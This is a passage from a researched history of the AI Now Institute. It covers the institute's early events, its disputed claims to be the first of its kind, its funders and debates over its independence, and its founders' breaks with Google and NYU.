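Several of the events took up problems from the 2017 report. One working group studied where data sets come from and how people maintain them, the subject of the report's fifth recommendation. A workshop on immigration and automation, held with the Brennan Center for Justice and a privacy center at Georgetown Law, examined how the Trump administration used data to target immigrants. In the summer of 2018 the public learned that Immigration and Customs Enforcement had altered its risk assessment program to recommend detention for everyone in custody. Testing such a program for statistical bias would miss the main problem, which is that officials chose its recommendation in advance.

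The institute also held a roundtable in Berlin on inequality and bias, and more than 1,000 people registered for its 2018 symposium. In the December report, the institute used the reasoning behind its own structure to advise other universities. It said AI programs should expand beyond computer science and engineering because those departments do not train people to study the social world.

### The claims to be first

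At the launch, NYU Tandon described AI Now as the first institute of its kind, one that brought together experts from computer science, economics, law and other fields to study the responsible creation and use of AI. It also said AI Now was the first AI research institute founded and led by women. Several organizations had already started similar work.

| Organization | Start | Setting | Subject |
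|---|---|---|---|
| Data & Society | 2013 | Independent nonprofit in New York | Social effects of data-driven technology, including AI |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | Announced December 2015, opened October 2016 | University of Cambridge, with partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley | Opportunities and risks of AI, in the near and long term |
| Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund | January 2017 | Grant fund anchored at existing centers at Harvard and MIT | Ethics, accountability and governance of AI |
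| 3A Institute | Announced September 2017 | Australian National University | Effects of AI and data on humanity, and a new branch of engineering |
| AI Now Institute | Launched November 2017 | NYU | Social implications of AI |

Data & Society had the most similar approach. The researcher danah boyd, who like Crawford worked at Microsoft, founded it to study how data-driven technology affects society, which included AI from early on. But it was independent of any university, and its subject was wider than AI.

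The Harvard and MIT program was a fund rather than an institute. Omidyar Network (2017), one of its main backers, announced that donors had committed $27 million to bring the humanities and social sciences into AI development. The MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, both much older than the fund, would anchor it and run a joint fellowship. Its agenda overlapped heavily with AI Now's, including on what controls were needed to limit AI's harm to society. The announcement listed AI Now's upcoming July symposium among the "existing efforts" that the fund would complement, so the donors did not regard themselves as first either.

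The strongest counterexample is the Leverhulme Centre at Cambridge, a university center with philosophers, computer scientists and social scientists that opened 13 months before AI Now's launch. The Cambridge center came first even if AI Now is dated to 2016, as Whittaker did, because AI Now was then a symposium and a report, and the Leverhulme Trust had announced its £10 million grant for the center in December 2015. But the Leverhulme Centre also studied the nature of intelligence and the long-term future of AI, while AI Now concentrated on systems already in use.

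The Australian institute had a similarly broad membership. Startup Daily's *Australian National University partners with CSIRO’s Data61 to tackle AI regulations* (2017) reported its creation on 5 September, ten weeks before the NYU launch, and named policy responses to AI as a key aim. Computerworld reported that the institute would study AI's effects on humanity across disciplines. The ANU School of Cybernetics describes the institute's main purpose as creating a new branch of engineering for AI and for systems that link computers to the physical world.

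The AI Now Institute was therefore not the first university institute to study AI's effects across disciplines. In 2018 it called itself "the first university research center focused specifically on AI's social significance", which is defensible if "specifically" excludes centers that also had other aims.

Fleming wrongly called AI Now the first women-led AI research institute. Daniela Rus had directed MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory since 2012, and the anthropologist Genevieve Bell already led the 3A Institute. NYU Tandon's version, "founded and led by women", is harder to refute, because Rus took over an existing laboratory and Data61, the data research arm of Australia's national science agency, co-founded the 3A Institute. Data & Society, which boyd had founded, was not specifically an AI institute.

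By December 2018 the AI Now Institute described itself only as "one of the few women-led AI institutes in the world". That was a safer claim, since more than 80 percent of professors in the field were men, according to figures Whittaker gave Congress the next year.

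## The early funders and the dispute over independence

Foundations gave most of the early money that appears in public records, and the MacArthur Foundation in Chicago gave the most. The MacArthur Foundation's *New York University*, a list of its grants to the university, shows $25,000 for the 2016 symposium, $10,000 for the 2017 symposium and $1.5 million in 2017 for the institute itself. The last grant, which was general support for the institute's work as a whole, averaged about $353,000 a year over four years and three months. That was enough to pay for a handful of researchers, but far short of the staff of nearly 100 the founders had in mind.

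In October 2017 the Ford Foundation approved $250,000 for a civil rights program associate, who would guide research on how AI affects people's rights. The Ethics and Governance of AI Fund, which Harvard and MIT ran together, also gave AI Now a grant. *Ethics and governance of AI evaluation report* (Etulain, Barry and Horváth, 2022), a review for the fund's backers, lists $662,000 for AI Now. Work under this grant included the July 2017 symposium, the proposal for algorithmic impact assessments, research on AI and gender, and briefings for the Congressional Black Caucus. Apart from the two centers that anchored the fund, only The Markup, a news organization, and Harvard's Shorenstein Center received more.

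The evidence for other funders is weaker. Civic Tech Field Guide, an online directory, lists $1.5 million from Luminate, a philanthropic organization formerly part of Omidyar Network. InfluenceWatch's *AI Now Institute*, a profile that relies on the institute's website as of June 2024, lists Microsoft Research and DeepMind as past funders but gives no amounts.

| Funder | Amount | Date | Purpose | Evidence |
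|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacArthur Foundation | $25,000 | 2016 | First symposium | Funder's record |
| MacArthur Foundation | $10,000 | 2017 | Second symposium | Funder's record |
| MacArthur Foundation | $1,500,000 | 2017, for 4 years and 3 months | General support | Funder's record |
| Ford Foundation | $250,000 | Approved October 2017, for January 2018 to August 2020 | Civil rights post | Funder's record |
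| Ethics and Governance of AI Fund | $662,000 | From 2017 | Symposium, research and policy work | Evaluation for the fund's backers |
| Luminate | $1,500,000 | 2017 | Not stated | Directory only, unconfirmed |
| Microsoft Research | Unknown | Unknown | Not stated | InfluenceWatch, unconfirmed by the company |
| DeepMind | Unknown | Unknown | Not stated | InfluenceWatch, unconfirmed by the company |

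The confirmed grants add up to about $2.4 million. The Luminate grant would bring the total to about $3.9 million, but it may not be real. The directory lists it twice, both times dated 1 January 2017, which looks like a placeholder. The amount is also the same as MacArthur's, so someone may have entered MacArthur's grant under Luminate's name. Some of Luminate's money did reach AI Now indirectly, through the Harvard and MIT fund, to which Luminate gave $10 million.

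Google's and Microsoft's research groups supported the 2016 symposium. The following year, the AI Now Institute thanked only the Harvard and MIT fund, MacArthur and the MIT Media Lab for supporting the second symposium. Whittaker later said the institute still received company money, but nobody has published the amounts, so the companies may have given more than the foundations did.

Foundation support grew in 2019. The Ford Foundation approved another $250,000, this time for the institute's policy research on rights and liberties. The Sloan Foundation's record *New York University* lists a grant of $1,999,053 for a three-year study by Whittaker, Crawford and Jason Schultz of the data sets used to train and test AI systems. MacArthur also gave $15,000 in 2018 and $40,000 in 2019 for workshops on lawsuits over government algorithms.

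### Two employers

Crawford and Whittaker had a conflict of interest because Crawford worked for Microsoft and Whittaker for Google while they led an institute that studied the industry. They disclosed their company jobs. NYU Tandon listed these beside their university posts when it announced the launch, and the title page of the AI Now Institute's December 2018 report still gave both affiliations. Disclosure warns readers of possible bias, but it does not relieve the pressure of having two employers.

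Whittaker, who had worked at Google from July 2006 to July 2019, discussed that pressure in "Open Secrets", an interview with Jathan Sadowski and Thao Phan in *Economies of Virtue* (2022). She said Google commonly funded friendly academics, and its policy team would help shape their papers. A useful finding might then appear in a speech by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, to the European Commission.

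She said she had used her own position for the opposite purpose, sending "significant Google money" to critical work outside the company and passing some of it on to others. She still considered herself an example of the conflict. She said "no one batted an eye" at a technology worker founding a university institute, and she thought the ease of doing so showed how closely the industry and universities were tied.

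Her explanation starts around 2010, when large internet companies found that machine learning methods from earlier decades worked much better with the data and computing power they had accumulated. The companies hired academics at very high salaries, and many kept their university posts. Computer science departments needed the same data and computing power to keep their rankings, so they came to depend on the companies. By the time Crawford and Whittaker approached NYU, universities were used to dual appointments and welcomed company money.

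Whittaker's account is plausible, though NYU had other reasons to say yes. The founders had already held a symposium with the White House and attracted foundation money. Her account is better at explaining why their company jobs were no obstacle than why the university wanted the institute.

She was more critical of the companies' motives. When Sadowski compared internal critics to a military "red team", which plays the enemy so that its own side can prepare, she called the practice a containment strategy, in which a company gives critics a platform but no power over decisions and can then say it has consulted them. She thought Microsoft Research, where Crawford worked, served a similar purpose. She also rejected the idea that academics can ignore who funds them, and said that she had never for a second forgotten who paid her.

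### The critique of industry-funded ethics

Rodrigo Ochigame argued more broadly against such arrangements in *The Invention of "Ethical AI"*, published in The Intercept in 2019. He had spent 14 months as a graduate researcher in the AI ethics group of Joichi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab. Ochigame left in August 2019, after Ito acknowledged taking money from Jeffrey Epstein, a financier charged with sex trafficking.

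Ochigame argued that talk of "ethical AI" served companies that wanted to avoid strict laws. A government can leave a technology to voluntary principles, require technical changes that hardly affect profits, or restrict or ban its use. He thought companies generally accept voluntary principles and mild rules but oppose bans, and that research helps them when it treats the problem as one of correcting bias. He gave the example of face recognition. San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville, Massachusetts, had passed strict bans, while Microsoft lobbied in Washington State for a law that would require measures such as tests for bias. The police could keep using a system that passed the tests.

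Ochigame's most direct evidence came from the Partnership on AI, a group that Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon founded in 2016 and that the Media Lab had joined. In late 2018 the partnership's staff drafted a statement to California's Judicial Council about a law that would end cash bail and expand the pretrial use of risk assessment programs. Ochigame and three colleagues opposed the programs altogether, but the draft set out minimum requirements for using them responsibly. The final version added that many experts thought nobody should be detained on a score alone without an individual hearing. In private, Ito complained that the group's members "water down stuff we try to say". The Media Lab nevertheless stayed in the partnership.

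Company interests can also affect which questions researchers study, even when the researchers are honest. Cynthia Dwork, who later joined AI Now's advisory board, told Ochigame that she had long cared about discriminatory advertising. Her managers at Microsoft encouraged her to work on the problem because the company was developing an advertising system and wanted the system to be "free of regulatory problems". Ochigame did not doubt her intentions, and Microsoft declined to comment.

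He applied the critique to AI Now in one sentence, in a list of institutes with industry ties. He wrote that a Microsoft researcher had co-founded it and that Microsoft, Google and DeepMind had partly funded it. He did not say how much they gave or identify any finding that a funder had changed. He also said that some research on AI ethics was useful and nuanced, especially in the humanities and social sciences.

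Ochigame also criticized the Harvard and MIT fund but did not mention its grant to AI Now. Most of the fund's money came from Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn who sat on Microsoft's board. Etulain and colleagues put their contributions at $10 million each out of $26 million, counting Luminate's as Omidyar's. The fund's first director had led Google's public policy work on AI. Because the fund wanted to move quickly, most grants outside the two anchor centers went to organizations that the director or the centers already knew. But Omidyar also funded The Intercept, as Ochigame disclosed, so his money did not prevent an attack on a project he had financed.

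The AI Now Institute addresses such concerns in general terms on its website, saying that it does not allow funders or affiliated institutions, past or present, to dictate its areas of research or influence its findings, and that it believes its publications show this.

The institute's publications offer some evidence of its independence. Its first recommendation in 2017 was that public agencies stop using black-box systems, which would have cost software vendors business. At the 2016 symposium, Latanya Sweeney had already openly criticized Google, one of the event's supporters. However, the publications cannot show which topics the founders decided not to study.

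Ford paid for work on civil rights, and Sloan paid for work on data sets. These grants could make those subjects a larger part of the institute's work without influencing its findings. No early grant in the public record was specifically for safety and critical infrastructure, which may help explain why that domain developed so slowly. MacArthur's general support could have paid for such work, so the founders' own priorities probably mattered too.

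### The break with Google

A military contract made Whittaker's position at Google difficult. In late 2017, around the time of the NYU launch, she learned of Project Maven, under which Google was developing software to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon. Her job was to warn people about AI, and she concluded that the company was using her. In early 2018 she wrote an open letter against the contract that thousands of employees signed. Google flew her to California to debate the project three times in one day so that staff around the world could watch. The company later dropped the contract.

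In November 2018 Whittaker helped organize a walkout by more than 20,000 employees over Google's handling of sexual misconduct and discrimination. The following April, Google canceled its outside council on AI ethics after a backlash against one member. She wrote to colleagues that, after the cancellation, Google told her that her role would be "changed dramatically". According to the AI Now Institute's *Google Walkout Organizer Leaves Company After Claims of Retaliation*, she said she would have to "abandon" her work on AI ethics and her role at the institute if she wanted to stay at Google.

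She left that July. Daily Maverick's *Google protest leader Meredith Whittaker is leaving the company* (2019) quoted Chris Lu, a Google software engineer, describing her as a victim of retaliation. Whittaker herself said Google had tolerated her criticism until it hurt the company. The timing fits, since she had worked on AI Now for about three years by then. But it was apparently her organizing that provoked the company, so her departure is weak evidence about whether Google had tried to influence the institute's research.

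Crawford held both jobs for longer. InfluenceWatch still listed her at Microsoft's New York research lab in June 2024, but by then she was no longer active at AI Now.

### The break with NYU

Whittaker still faced pressure over money after leaving Google. She told Sadowski and Phan that NYU's engineering school, where the institute was based, had warned AI Now to align its views with those of other engineering centers. In early 2021 the school said that AI Now did not fit its strategy and would have to find another host. Late that year, by her account, the university said it would keep all of the institute's gift money, more than $4 million, which she described as "effectively stolen".

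The university had the stronger position because the institute was part of it. The MacArthur Foundation called AI Now "independent" in its 2017 grant description, but the foundation's records list NYU as the recipient, as do Ford's and Sloan's. Whittaker said that AI Now could sue or leave, but that as part of NYU it could not pay for a lawsuit. She did not name the donors, so it is unclear whether the $4 million included any of the grants above. That sum was more than all the confirmed grants from the institute's first two years combined.

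She believed that the engineering school saw AI Now as an obstacle to larger donations. To rise in the rankings, she argued, such a school needs research centers and computing equipment that technology companies pay for. The institute could bring in a $250,000 Ford grant and hire a couple of researchers, but Schmidt had just given Yale $15 million for an AI center. AI Now had been criticizing Schmidt directly, and she thought NYU would rather court him than defend the institute.

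That is her interpretation, and she offered no evidence that Schmidt or any other donor had asked NYU to act. The university does not seem to have answered her publicly, so its reasons for the separation and its view of who owned the money are unknown. The difference in the size of the donations gives NYU a possible motive, but a school can also close or move a center to focus on other research. Her more specific claims, about the warning and the money, concern things she would have known firsthand.

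Whittaker described the foundations as extremely supportive throughout. The most serious threat to the institute's work that she described came from the university, which complicates the usual argument about company money and independence. The university could threaten that work without altering a report, because it could decide whether to host AI Now and what happened to its funds.

### Independence and the current funders

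AI Now has operated independently since mid-2022 and takes no money from corporate donors, including technology companies. At first another nonprofit, Aspiration, served as its fiscal sponsor, receiving and managing money for AI Now while it had no charitable status. AI Now has since become a tax-exempt nonprofit itself. A university can no longer keep its funds, but AI Now also no longer has a large institution to support it if grants run out.

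The ban on corporate donations still allows money from personal fortunes made in technology. InfluenceWatch listed Omidyar Network and Luminate among AI Now's current funders in 2024. It also repeated a complaint by the Daily Wire, a conservative news site, that Omidyar-funded groups had used their influence to place people in federal agencies under President Biden. The Federal Trade Commission had appointed Whittaker, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, all of AI Now, as advisers on AI in November 2021. The shared funding is documented, but it does not show that Omidyar had any part in choosing them.

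Recent grants show that several early supporters have remained or returned. In November 2025 the Ford Foundation approved $367,500 in general support for one year of research on concentrated power in the technology industry. InfluenceWatch listed MacArthur as a past funder in 2024, but in February 2026 the MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI by and for People* announced $2 million for AI Now's work on national security and AI, $500,000 more than MacArthur's founding grant.

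Humanity AI, a joint fund whose ten founding partners include Ford, MacArthur and Omidyar Network, gave a further $500,000 for policy research on AI's effects on labor, climate and government (Ford Foundation, *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*). It announced the grant on 12 May 2026 (Omidyar Network, *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, 2026).

The three grants total almost $2.9 million, more than the confirmed grants from 2016 and 2017, without adjusting for inflation. AI Now says that its funding is generally not tied to specific projects, but the MacArthur and Humanity AI grants are for particular subjects, as several of the early grants were. Humanity AI gave another $500,000 in the same round to the Partnership on AI, the group Ochigame had urged the Media Lab to leave.
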